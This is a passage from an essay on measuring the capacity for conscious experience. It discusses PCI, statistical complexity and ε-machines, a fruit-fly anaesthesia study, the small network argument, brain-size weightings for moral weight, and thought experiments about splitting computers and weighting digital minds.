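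Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, explain that the response to the pulse depends on the position and direction of the coil, that signals from twitching scalp muscles are especially hard to remove, and that badly damaged cortex may not respond. A conscious patient could therefore score low because the pulse reached the wrong place.

### Dementia, psychedelics and seizures

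Results from people with Alzheimer's disease count against treating PCI as a simple scale of consciousness. *Evaluating Alzheimer's disease with the TMS-EEG perturbation complexity index* (Hagan, Buss and colleagues, 2026) used a newer version, PCI-ST, which counts transitions between states in the brain's response instead of compressing a table, so its scores are on a different scale. Scores averaged 20.1 in 28 people with Alzheimer's, about 29% lower than the average of 28.2 in 27 healthy people. Hagan and colleagues connect this to impaired attention and memory, which they regard as conscious processes. But somebody with early Alzheimer's can be wide awake and in pain, and it would be strange to call that person 29% less conscious. The simpler explanation is that the index also responds to the condition of the cortex.

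In 2017, Michael Schartner and colleagues reported that LSD, psilocybin and low doses of ketamine raised the Lempel–Ziv complexity of spontaneous brain activity above its normal waking level. A 2020 study by Farnes and colleagues also found a rise in spontaneous complexity with low-dose ketamine, but no rise in PCI. If more complexity meant more consciousness, the two measures would give conflicting results for the same people. *Psychedelics as a treatment for disorders of consciousness* considers giving psychedelics to patients. If a patient's score rose without any other sign of improvement, that would be evidence against treating the score as a level of consciousness.

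Generalised seizures fit PCI better, in principle. People lose consciousness even though much of the cortex is active and synchronised, so a measure of how widely activity spreads would overestimate how conscious they are. Casali and colleagues expect PCI to avoid this mistake because such activity is stereotyped, but they didn't test anyone during a seizure.

Averaging many responses protects PCI from random noise, but not from activity that looks random and repeats exactly. Suppose a pseudorandom number generator controls a grid of lights, and every pulse restarts the generator from the same point. The lights flash in the same random-looking sequence after each pulse, so averaging doesn't remove it. The grid would score close to 1, well above the highest score from an awake human in Casali's sample, although the generator's program can be a few lines long.

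### Causal states

Statistical complexity, a measure from the physics of complex systems, is not high for signals that are merely random, and it is the closest measure in brain research to the size of a minimal automaton. It is calculated from a process's causal states. Two past sequences belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could come next. This applies the equivalence used to minimize an automaton to the pasts of a random process. The causal states and the transitions between them make up the process's ε-machine, the smallest model that predicts the process as well as its past allows.

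One could simply count the causal states. More often, researchers calculate the statistical complexity,

*C* = −Σ *P*(*s*) log₂ *P*(*s*),

where *P*(*s*) is the proportion of time the process spends in causal state *s*, and the sum covers all the causal states. *C* is the average number of bits about the past that an ideal predictor has to keep. If all *n* states are equally common, this equals log₂ *n*, and otherwise it is smaller.

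A fair coin has one causal state, because heads and tails are equally likely whatever came before. The process spends all its time in that state, so *C* is 0 bits.

In an alternating sequence of 0s and 1s, predicting the next symbol requires knowing the last one. This gives two causal states, each occupied half the time, so *C* is 1 bit.

Now take a random sequence that never has two zeros in a row. After a 0 the next symbol is always 1, and after a 1 it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. There are again two causal states, one for pasts that end in 1 and one for pasts that end in 0. Half of the 1s lead to a 0, and a 0 can arise in no other way, so 0s are half as common as 1s. The process spends 2/3 of its time in the first state and 1/3 in the second, which gives

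*C* = −(2/3) log₂(2/3) − (1/3) log₂(1/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

| Sequence | Causal states | Statistical complexity | Lempel–Ziv complexity of a very long sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 bits | 1 |
| No two zeros in a row | 2 | 0.92 bits | 0.67 |
| Alternating | 2 | 1 bit | 0 |

The two measures rank these sequences in opposite orders. Coin tosses get the maximum Lempel–Ziv score because they can't be compressed, and a statistical complexity of 0 because past tosses don't help predict future ones.

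Statistical complexity can also be very different from the state count of the machine that produced the sequence. If someone feeds coin tosses into the 100-cell shift register and records only the output, the recording is also a sequence of coin tosses. It has one causal state, although the register's minimal automaton has 2^100 states. The automaton describes how the register responds to any input, while the ε-machine describes only the recorded output.

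A regular clock has a much higher statistical complexity than a series of coin flips. If a clock emits one pulse per second and a researcher records a symbol every millisecond, ideal prediction requires knowing which of the 1,000 milliseconds in the cycle comes next. The process therefore has 1,000 causal states and a statistical complexity of about 10 bits.

### Thirteen anaesthetised flies

Muñoz, Leung and colleagues (2019), in *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, estimated ε-machines from brain recordings of 13 fruit flies. They inserted a probe with 16 electrodes across about half of each brain and recorded for 18 seconds while the fly was awake, then for 18 seconds under the anaesthetic isoflurane, when it no longer reacted to puffs of air. Subtracting the signals of neighbouring electrodes left 15 channels. Each channel provided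 1,000 readings a second, which the researchers turned into 1s and 0s according to whether they were above the median.

An algorithm then built an ε-machine for each recording. It starts with as few causal states as possible and adds one when a past sequence's prediction of the next symbol differs from that of every existing state by more than chance would explain. Researchers have to choose how many past symbols it uses, and Muñoz and colleagues tried every memory length from 2 to 11 symbols, or 2 to 11 milliseconds.

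In one channel of one fly, with a memory length of 3 symbols, statistical complexity was 2.96 bits when the fly was awake and 1.88 bits under anaesthesia. Across all the flies, anaesthesia had no significant effect apart from memory length. However, as memory length increased, the waking recordings became increasingly more complex than the anaesthetised ones, and this trend was highly significant. With a memory length of only 2, the recordings from anaesthetised flies were more complex.

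Eight of the 15 channels had significantly higher complexity in awake flies at one or more of the longer memory lengths. But the researchers tested 150 combinations of channel and memory length without correcting for multiple comparisons, and about seven or eight would be significant by chance if the drug had no effect. The overall trend is therefore better evidence than the result from any single channel.

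Muñoz and colleagues also built ε-machines from the recordings read backwards. The forward and backward machines needed about the same number of bits in both conditions, but they differed more from each other when the flies were awake. They conclude that anaesthetised brains become less structured and more reversible in time. They suggest doing the same analysis on human EEG, where the results could be checked against people's reports.

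The waking fly's score of 2.96 bits is almost the highest possible. With two symbols and a memory of 3, there are only 8 possible pasts, so there can be at most 8 causal states and 3 bits. Coin tosses would also make the 8 pasts about equally common, but the algorithm should merge them all into one state and report 0 bits. The fly's score therefore deserves some caution, because its size can depend on whether the algorithm detects quite small differences between pasts.

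A coin that repeats its last result 51% of the time has two causal states, because the last toss slightly changes the odds of the next. Its statistical complexity is 1 bit, compared with 0 for a fair coin. With 18,000 tosses, as many as there are readings in each fly recording, the difference in odds would usually be too small to pass the significance test that Muñoz and colleagues used, and the estimate would be 0 bits. With ten times as many tosses, the test would usually detect the difference, and the estimate would be 1 bit. Lempel–Ziv complexity would hardly change, because the coin is still almost perfectly unpredictable.

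### How the settings change the score

Muñoz and colleagues found that changing the strictness of the significance test made no difference within the range they tried. Other settings can matter a lot, even for a noiseless signal. Suppose a voltage repeats the values 1, 5, 3, 5 indefinitely.

| Threshold | Sampling | Memory | Repeating symbols | Statistical complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | once per value | long enough | 01 | 1 bit |
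| 2 | once per value | long enough | 0111 | 2 bits |
| 4 | twice per value | long enough | 0011 | 2 bits |
| 2 | once per value | 1 symbol | 0111 | 0.81 bits |

With a threshold of 4, the values 1 and 3 both become 0, so the two halves of the cycle look alike and there are only two positions to track. With a threshold of 2, the halves look different and there are four positions. If the memory is one symbol, though, the algorithm can only use the last symbol, 0 or 1, which reduces the estimate to 0.81 bits.

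Faster sampling can even make a fair coin look structured. If each toss appears twice in the recording, predicting the next symbol requires knowing whether it is a new toss or a copy and, if it is a copy, of which symbol. The process now has three causal states. Its statistical complexity rises from 0 to 1.5 bits, while its normalised Lempel–Ziv score falls from 1 to 0.5 because every second symbol is redundant.

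A long memory and a sensible sampling rate would help, but the length of the recording limits the memory. A memory of 11 binary symbols allows 2,048 possible pasts, so an 18-second fly recording contains each only about nine times on average. Statistical complexity was still rising at that length, which means that the flies' activity had a longer memory than the analysis could capture. PCI also depends on settings, including the statistical threshold in step 3, so Sinitsyn and colleagues had to use the same procedure as Casarotto's group to use the same cut-off.

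Researchers can still compare recordings within one kind of brain. If they keep the electrodes, threshold, sampling rate and memory the same, a consistent difference between waking and anaesthesia reflects a real difference in brain activity. For PCI, people's reports also give good reason to think that the difference is associated with consciousness. Flies give no reports, so Muñoz and colleagues' result links complexity to whether a fly is awake and responsive, but doesn't show whether it experiences anything in either condition.

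### Comparing different kinds of system

A score that tracks the level of consciousness in people may not correctly rank people, flies and machines by their capacity for experience. Similarly, heart rate is a good guide to how hard one person is working, but not to how hard different species are working, because a resting mouse has a much faster pulse than a sprinter.

The fly measure's settings alone rule out most comparisons of capacity. With binary symbols and a memory length of 11, no system, however complex, can score more than 11 bits. The clock with 1,000 causal states could score close to 10 bits if the memory were long enough, and the score would not distinguish it from a brain. Recording more channels would raise the limit, but the score would then depend partly on the number of electrodes.

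PCI is designed to remove the effect of size. Researchers divide each table's score by that of a random table, which lets them compare tables of different sizes but also means that a small network and a human cortex could both score 0.5. Casarotto and colleagues use "capacity for consciousness" to mean that a patient's brain may be able to support consciousness in its present condition, not that it could have a wide range of experiences.

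The cut-off of 0.31 has no obvious meaning outside the human brain. Researchers found it by sending pulses to the cortex of people who could report what they had experienced, and recording the response with electrodes on the scalp. Someone could disturb a computer chip and compress its response, but they would have to decide which components correspond to points on the cortex, how strong a pulse should be and how many milliseconds to record. Arsiwalla, Solé and colleagues (2017) place animals and machines on common scales of complexity in *The Morphospace of Consciousness*, but acknowledge that comparing such values between artificial and biological systems is not always straightforward, because the two process information in completely different materials. To calibrate the scale for chips, researchers would need some chips they already knew to be conscious and others they knew were not.

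## Turning a size into a judgement about experience

Suppose researchers agreed on how to measure every system and arrived at one bit per neuron, or 86 billion bits for a person and 1 million for a honeybee. Nobody could tell from these figures alone whether the bee has any experience, how much less it can experience than the person, or whether two bees with identical brain activity have twice as much experience as one.

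### Setting a minimum

Many theories of consciousness pick out a feature of brain activity that seems to accompany awareness, such as signals that loop back to their source. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) pointed out in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that tiny networks can have these features too.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A network that has it |
|---|---|
| Signals that loop back | 2 neurons connected to each other |
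| A closed loop of perception and action | 2 neurons, for a thermostat's sensor and its switch |
| Neurons that fire in synchrony | 3 interconnected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable pattern | 7 neurons |
| A 1998 measure of complexity by Tononi and Edelman | 9 neurons |

Few people would say that two connected neurons are conscious, so Herzog and colleagues conclude that each of these theories leaves something out.

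The nine-neuron network matters most for size measures. It has three clusters of three neurons, with weak connections between the clusters. Each neuron's state is a string of bits, and the neurons in a cluster agree on one bit at a time by majority vote. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, the third 25 and so on, so they can agree on any number of bits in under 200 milliseconds. In theory, a network of nine neurons can therefore have any number of states. Real neurons are too noisy and slow for this, which weakens the example as an objection to a theory about brains. But electronic components can have far more states than a neuron, so a network with few parts can still have a large number of states.

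Herzog and colleagues object to requiring a minimum number of neurons for consciousness. They describe a row of ten billion neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, and see no reason to think it is more capable of consciousness than a row of three.

*Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) reviews 13 theories against a list of tests, including the small network argument. A SelfAwarePatterns blog post, *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020), explains that many theories, taken literally, require only about a dozen neurons for consciousness, and that IIT's proponents explicitly accept this.

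A system may not need many more to satisfy global workspace theory. Shiller (2022) argues in *Google could build a conscious AI in three months* that a small team of programmers could quickly build a system that meets the theory's stated requirements. It would have a central store of information and several modules, such as memory or perception, that read from and write to the store. The modules wouldn't have to perform well, because the theory sets no standard of competence. In the comments, Michael St. Jules estimated that fewer than 1,000 neurons, and very probably 100 or fewer, could provide perception, a workspace, a record of attention and representations of the system's own states. His estimate allows one neuron to stand for an internal state and a second to represent that state, which is a very minimal kind of representation.

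St. Jules doesn't conclude that 100 neurons would be conscious. In an earlier post, *Physical theories of consciousness reduce to panpsychism*, he argued that such theories imply consciousness is nearly everywhere, but he later decided he had applied them too broadly. He now thinks some of them only identify which brain activity goes with people's reports of experience. Shiller replies that theorists who would exclude the crude system rarely say what it lacks.

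Some theorists say what a small network lacks. In higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state. Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, defend a version in which the brain must distinguish activity caused by the outside world from activity it generates itself, and meaningful signals from noise. It must then pass the result to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. A few neurons arranged in two layers cannot do this. Naccache (2020), who helped develop workspace theory, thinks it can also answer the argument.

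Michel and Lau's answer is principled because it specifies an ability and leaves the size open. If forming beliefs turned out to require at least a million bits of state, a million bits would be a necessary condition for consciousness, and we would know why. But the beliefs would be what matters, since a shift register with a billion cells would pass the size test without having any beliefs.

A minimum size looks ad hoc unless it is tied to an ability. It can exclude small, simple systems but not large, simple ones, such as the row of ten billion neurons. If the cut-off is sharp, adding a single bit to a system could also make it conscious. Human evidence can't show where to put the cut-off, because everyone who can report an experience has a brain with billions of neurons. For some systems, the result would depend entirely on the interface. The language model described earlier has 16.6 million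 bits with its weights fixed and up to 16 trillion if training counts, so a minimum of 1 billion bits could exclude it or admit it depending on whether training counts.

A theorist can instead accept that very small networks have a tiny amount of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues ask whether connecting two conscious networks of three neurons each would merge them into one subject, leave them as two, or make many new groups of neurons each conscious. Under IIT's rule, only the patch with the highest φₛ among those that overlap is conscious. A theorist who simply counts states would need to add a similar rule.

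### States, bits or neurons

If a system gains an on-or-off element that works independently of the rest, its number of states doubles, but its size in bits grows by one. These are two ways of writing the same count, but they lead to very different estimates of how much more one system can experience than another.

If neurons are either on or off, *n* neurons have 2^*n* possible states, so the number of neurons is already the base-2 logarithm of the number of states. Taking the logarithm again greatly reduces the difference between a person and a bee. The table compares five scales, assuming 86 billion neurons for a person, 1 million for a bee, and 50,000 bees in a hive.

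| Scale | Bees that equal one person | People that equal one hive |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states, 2^*n* | a number with about 25.9 billion digits | practically 0 |
| Bits or neurons, *n* | 86,000 | 0.58 |
| *n*^0.4 | about 94 | about 530 |
| log *n* | about 1.8 | about 27,400 |
| Every individual equal | 1 | 50,000 |

A fair argument for using bits is that they add up across separate systems. Two of the three-state thermostats from the opening, taken together as one system, have 9 states, or 3.17 bits, which is twice the 1.58 bits of one thermostat. If we used the number of states instead, two people in separate rooms who never interact would have vastly more capacity as a pair than the sum of their separate capacities.

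Within a single mind, though, the number of states may be closer to what we want to know. Someone who can see any of 1,000 colours while hearing any of 1,000 sounds can have a million different combined experiences. "Capacity for experience" could mean the range of possible experiences, in which case a million seems the natural answer, or it could mean an amount, in which case about 20 bits may be better.

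A more basic fault with the logarithm of the number of neurons is that its ratios depend on the unit. If we count neurons in thousands, the person has 86 million units and the bee has 1,000, and the ratio of their logarithms rises from 1.8 to about 2.6. If we count in millions, the bee's logarithm is 0 and the ratio is undefined.

The scale *n*^0.4 comes from Tomasik's Reducing Suffering essay on brain size, where he uses it for moral weight. A human has roughly 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that the human matters at most 100 times as much, and an exponent of 2/5 converts 100,000 into 100. He offers this only as a quick approximation. The formula can't provide evidence about how much cockroaches matter, because he chose the exponent to fit his opinion about them.

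With any exponent below 1, dividing a system also increases the total weight. If a surgeon could separate one brain into two working halves, each half would have about 76% of the original weight on this scale, so the total would rise by about 52%.

### Whether a bigger brain matters more

Tomasik gives arguments for and against weighting animals by brain size and remains undecided. He thinks the answer, like his weights for interpretations, depends partly on what people care about.

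He reports a suggestion from Robert Wiblin in favour of size. If an animal had a mouse's brain plus a lot of extra machinery, and could do everything the mouse can and more, it seems reasonable that the extra abilities should count for something. Larger brains also carry out more operations in parallel. The small regions that produce pleasure occupy about a cubic centimetre in people and a cubic millimetre in rodents, a ratio of about 1,000 that roughly matches the ratio of neurons.

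He argues against size as a measure by comparing a man called Harry with a snail called Sam. Harry is exercising to music when 500 neurons signal pain in his knee, while his brain also generates 500 pleasant signals. When the pain signals drop to 50, Harry decides that his knee is fine. Sam has only 5 pleasant signals when an experimenter gives him a shock that produces 50 pain signals, and he recoils at once. Harry barely notices 50 pain signals, but the same number outweighs everything else for Sam.

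Carl Shulman, who discussed the essay with Tomasik, replied that absolute strength might still matter. If someone turned all of Harry's pleasures and pains down by a factor of ten, Harry could still make most of his choices, but he would remember that his earlier experiences had been stronger. Tomasik accepts that Harry might, but points out that Sam would say the same about his own past.

Judging each experience only against an animal's own range leads to strange results for very simple systems. A branch predictor is a circuit in a computer chip that predicts which instruction will come next. It can only be right or wrong, so every wrong prediction is the worst thing that can happen to it. Hardly anyone would equate that with the worst thing that can happen to a zebra. A minimum complexity would exclude the circuit, but Tomasik prefers a weight that rises gradually, because a minimum would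 treat two almost identical animals very differently if one fell just above it and the other just below.

The number of neurons is also a poor guide to what an animal can do. Researchers have listed 59 distinct behaviours in worker honeybees and 22 in North American moose. These counts depend on how finely the researchers divide behaviour, but only very biased counting could hide a difference as large as the difference in neurons. Tomasik adds that many of the extra neurons in a large brain control a larger body or repeat the same circuit for greater precision.

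He also separates the effect of one injury from the value of a whole life. In a deliberately simple example, he treats a human brain as a million groups of neurons, each about the size of an insect's brain. At an average moment 100,000 of the groups are suffering, and a punch in the face raises the number to 200,000. The punch therefore adds 100,000 groups' worth of suffering, although the brain is a million times the size of an insect's. Over a lifetime, the human brain does count a million times as much as the insect's, if the insect also spends a tenth of its time suffering. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that one brain can have different weights for different questions.

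### Smaller minds inside a large one

Tomasik's example assumes that parts of a brain can suffer. The argument for this begins with a group of neurons that would be conscious on its own, perhaps because it is as complex as an insect's brain. If such a group stays conscious inside a larger brain, a human head contains many conscious subjects besides the one who talks.

If there is one subject for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken's brain, a human brain contains about 390 subjects. Someone who treats the argument's two premises as independent and gives each a probability of 20% gives the conclusion a probability of 4%. The expected number of subjects in a human head is then about 17, because 4% of 390 is nearly 16 and the ordinary single subject adds about one more. A small chance of many hidden subjects can therefore dominate the result when someone uses expected values.

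But if even small groups of neurons can be conscious, chickens have hidden subjects too. With one subject for every 10,000 neurons, a person has 8.6 million and a chicken has 22,000, so the ratio is still about 390 to 1. Tiny animals gain the most from this assumption, because a standard that small groups of neurons can meet is one that mites and ants can meet too.

A functionalist can reasonably reject hidden subjects because a group of neurons deep in the visual cortex probably has no state that plays the role of pain, however complex the group is. Someone who relies on size alone can't give this reason, because any part of a brain that receives and sends signals has an automaton with some number of states. These parts can also overlap. There are 2^86,000,000,000 ways to choose a set of neurons from a human brain, and without a rule for choosing among them, a count of subjects is meaningless.

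### Splitting a computer in two

In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered a digital brain whose wires are thick enough to divide lengthwise. While the program runs, someone slides an insulator down the middle of every wire and logic gate. The same signals continue on both sides, but no current crosses the insulator. Tomasik explains in *Which Computations Do I Care About?* that many people feel this can't double the amount of experience, since the brain's owner wouldn't notice anything.

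If splitting a computer's wires lengthwise with an insulator leaves the total amount of experience the same, each half has half as much as the original, so a computer with thicker wires has more experience than a thinner one running the same program. Bostrom instead thinks that the insulator turns one mind into two, because a change in the current on one side would no longer affect the other, and that the thickness of the wires doesn't matter. If someone insulates only some of the gates, the two computations are partly shared and partly separate. Tomasik suggests that there might then be something like one and a half minds, although he isn't sure that Bostrom would agree.

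Another version of the thought experiment uses a computer that runs on water, in which a flowing stream stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two streams collide and fall into the output pipe, while a single stream shoots past it and drains away. An XOR gate swaps the drain and the output. These gates are enough to build any digital circuit, and because their shape is the same from front to back, a thin sheet can cut all of them in half at once. Pressing a button lowers the sheet and leaves two complete computers, and dye added to one never reaches the other. Pressing it again lifts the sheet and makes them one computer.

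If each running computer has its own mind, the button creates and removes minds without adding any water. After ten rounds of halving there would be 1,024 minds. If identical computations share one mind instead, the button changes nothing, but this view has a problem when the halves begin to differ. If one bit in one half changes, either a complete second mind appears at once, or it arrives gradually and there is a fraction of a mind for a while, or it appears suddenly at some later point. The shared-mind view also has the unpleasant moral consequence that someone could reduce three suffering people to one by making their brain states identical, even if that meant making the least unhappy of them feel worse.

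The minimal automaton doesn't help choose between these views, because it is the same for the original computer and each half. Suppose it has 20 bits. If we treat the two halves as a single system, the pair still has 20 bits when both halves always get the same inputs, because they stay in step, but it may have up to 40 if we can give them different inputs. The sheet is in place in both cases, so whether the count doubles depends on the interface. Φ changes more clearly, since the pair has a Φ of 0 as one system while each half keeps the original computer's value. But a theorist still has to decide whether to add the two values.

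Some theories would connect the amount of experience to a physical quantity, such as the energy in an electromagnetic field. Splitting the system would then divide the experience without increasing it, but thickness would matter again. Tomasik finds it implausible that doubling the thickness of an electronic brain's wires could affect its experience, because the brain couldn't tell the difference from the inside. He admits that this test assumes we already know how many minds there are, which the insulator puts in doubt.

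### How briefly one can locate an experience

Another way to assign an amount of experience is to ask how short a program could pick that experience out of a complete description of the world. Hal Finney, Wei Dai and Paul Christiano have each discussed versions of this idea. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, applies it to digital copies of human minds. He assumes that the describable part of an experience, such as which colours look similar, has a mathematical structure *Q*. The weight of the experience is then approximately

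2^−*K*(*Q*),

where *K*(*Q*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *Q*. Tomasik gives interpretations of a physical system the same kind of weight. Leuenberger expects the shortest program for a human experience to do four things:

1. Compute the whole history of the universe from simple laws.
2. Find the place and time of the mind in that history.
3. Translate the physical events there into a description of the computation the mind performs.
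4. Work out *Q* from that computation.

A longer program gives an experience a lower weight, because it takes more instructions to pick the experience out. This is the opposite of using program length to measure a system's complexity, where a longer program means a higher score. If each bit of a program is chosen by a coin toss, a particular 100-bit program comes up with probability 2^−100, and a particular 101-bit program is half as likely. Each extra bit halves the weight, so if one experience needs δ more bits than another, the odds are 2^δ to 1 against the one with the longer program, or about a million to one for a difference of 20 bits.

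In its full form, this weighting adds up the weights of all the programs that output the experience, not just the shortest. A program might find the computation by giving the coordinates of a point inside a wire. A wire twice as thick contains twice as many suitable points, so about twice as many programs work and the weight doubles. Sliding in Bostrom's thin insulator removes hardly any points, so the total stays about the same, with half on each side. This result is attractive because it needs no separate rule for copies, but anyone who accepts it must also accept that thicker wires bring more experience.

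Leuenberger's own example is a philosopher in a room with a red door and a blue door. A scientist has scanned the philosopher's brain and is running a simulation of the brain, the body and the room. Neither the original nor the copy can tell which one it is. The original gets a large reward for leaving by the red door and nothing for leaving by the blue one. The copy dies painlessly if it chooses the blue door and is tortured to death if it chooses the red one. Leuenberger advises the philosopher to choose red.

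His reason is the third step of the program. In a biological brain, he argues, the movements of electric charge already come close to describing what the neurons are doing. In a computer, a program must read the currents as binary digits and then translate those digits into the shapes and voltages of simulated neurons. This translation takes far more than 20 bits of software, so he concludes that the philosopher is almost certainly the original. He then treats the odds as a ratio of amounts of consciousness, so that an ordinary digital emulation would be "orders of magnitude less conscious" than the brain it copies. Hardware built to resemble neurons might be more conscious than such an emulation, and could in principle have more experience than a brain.

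The digital copy may not need the longer program. The third step has to specify where the simulator stores each neuron's voltage, but it doesn't have to contain the simulator's code, which might be millions of times longer. A computer's memory is also very regular, whereas a program that reads a living brain has to separate the relevant charges from messy chemistry. Leuenberger acknowledges that nobody can calculate the lengths accurately yet. Without at least an estimate of both, it is uncertain which program is longer.

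The choice of universal machine makes this worse. If the constant in the invariance theorem is 5,000 bits, changing the machine can shift the difference between two program lengths by up to 10,000 bits. That uncertainty might be tolerable in a length, but when lengths are converted to weights, it could change the odds by a factor of about 10^3,010.

The step from odds to amounts is also doubtful. If I think the odds are a million to one that an unsigned letter came from Anna rather than Bob, it doesn't follow that any letter from Bob is a millionth of a letter. Leuenberger argues by analogy with crowds. If there are 1,000 people in one place and 10 in another, you are 100 times more likely to be in the first place, which also contains 100 times as much consciousness. But in that case we derive the odds from a known number of people. In the room there is one original and one copy, and both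 choose the red door by the same reasoning. The copy is then tortured, and the weighting itself is the only reason to think this hardly matters.

Leuenberger compares only minds that function in the same way, and extending his formula to other minds gives stranger results. He notes that the experience of an animal with very few neurons might contain less information than the four-step program, in which case the shortest program would just print *Q*. An experience that takes 100 bits to print would then have far more weight than a human experience that takes 10,000 bits to locate, even if no such animal had ever lived.
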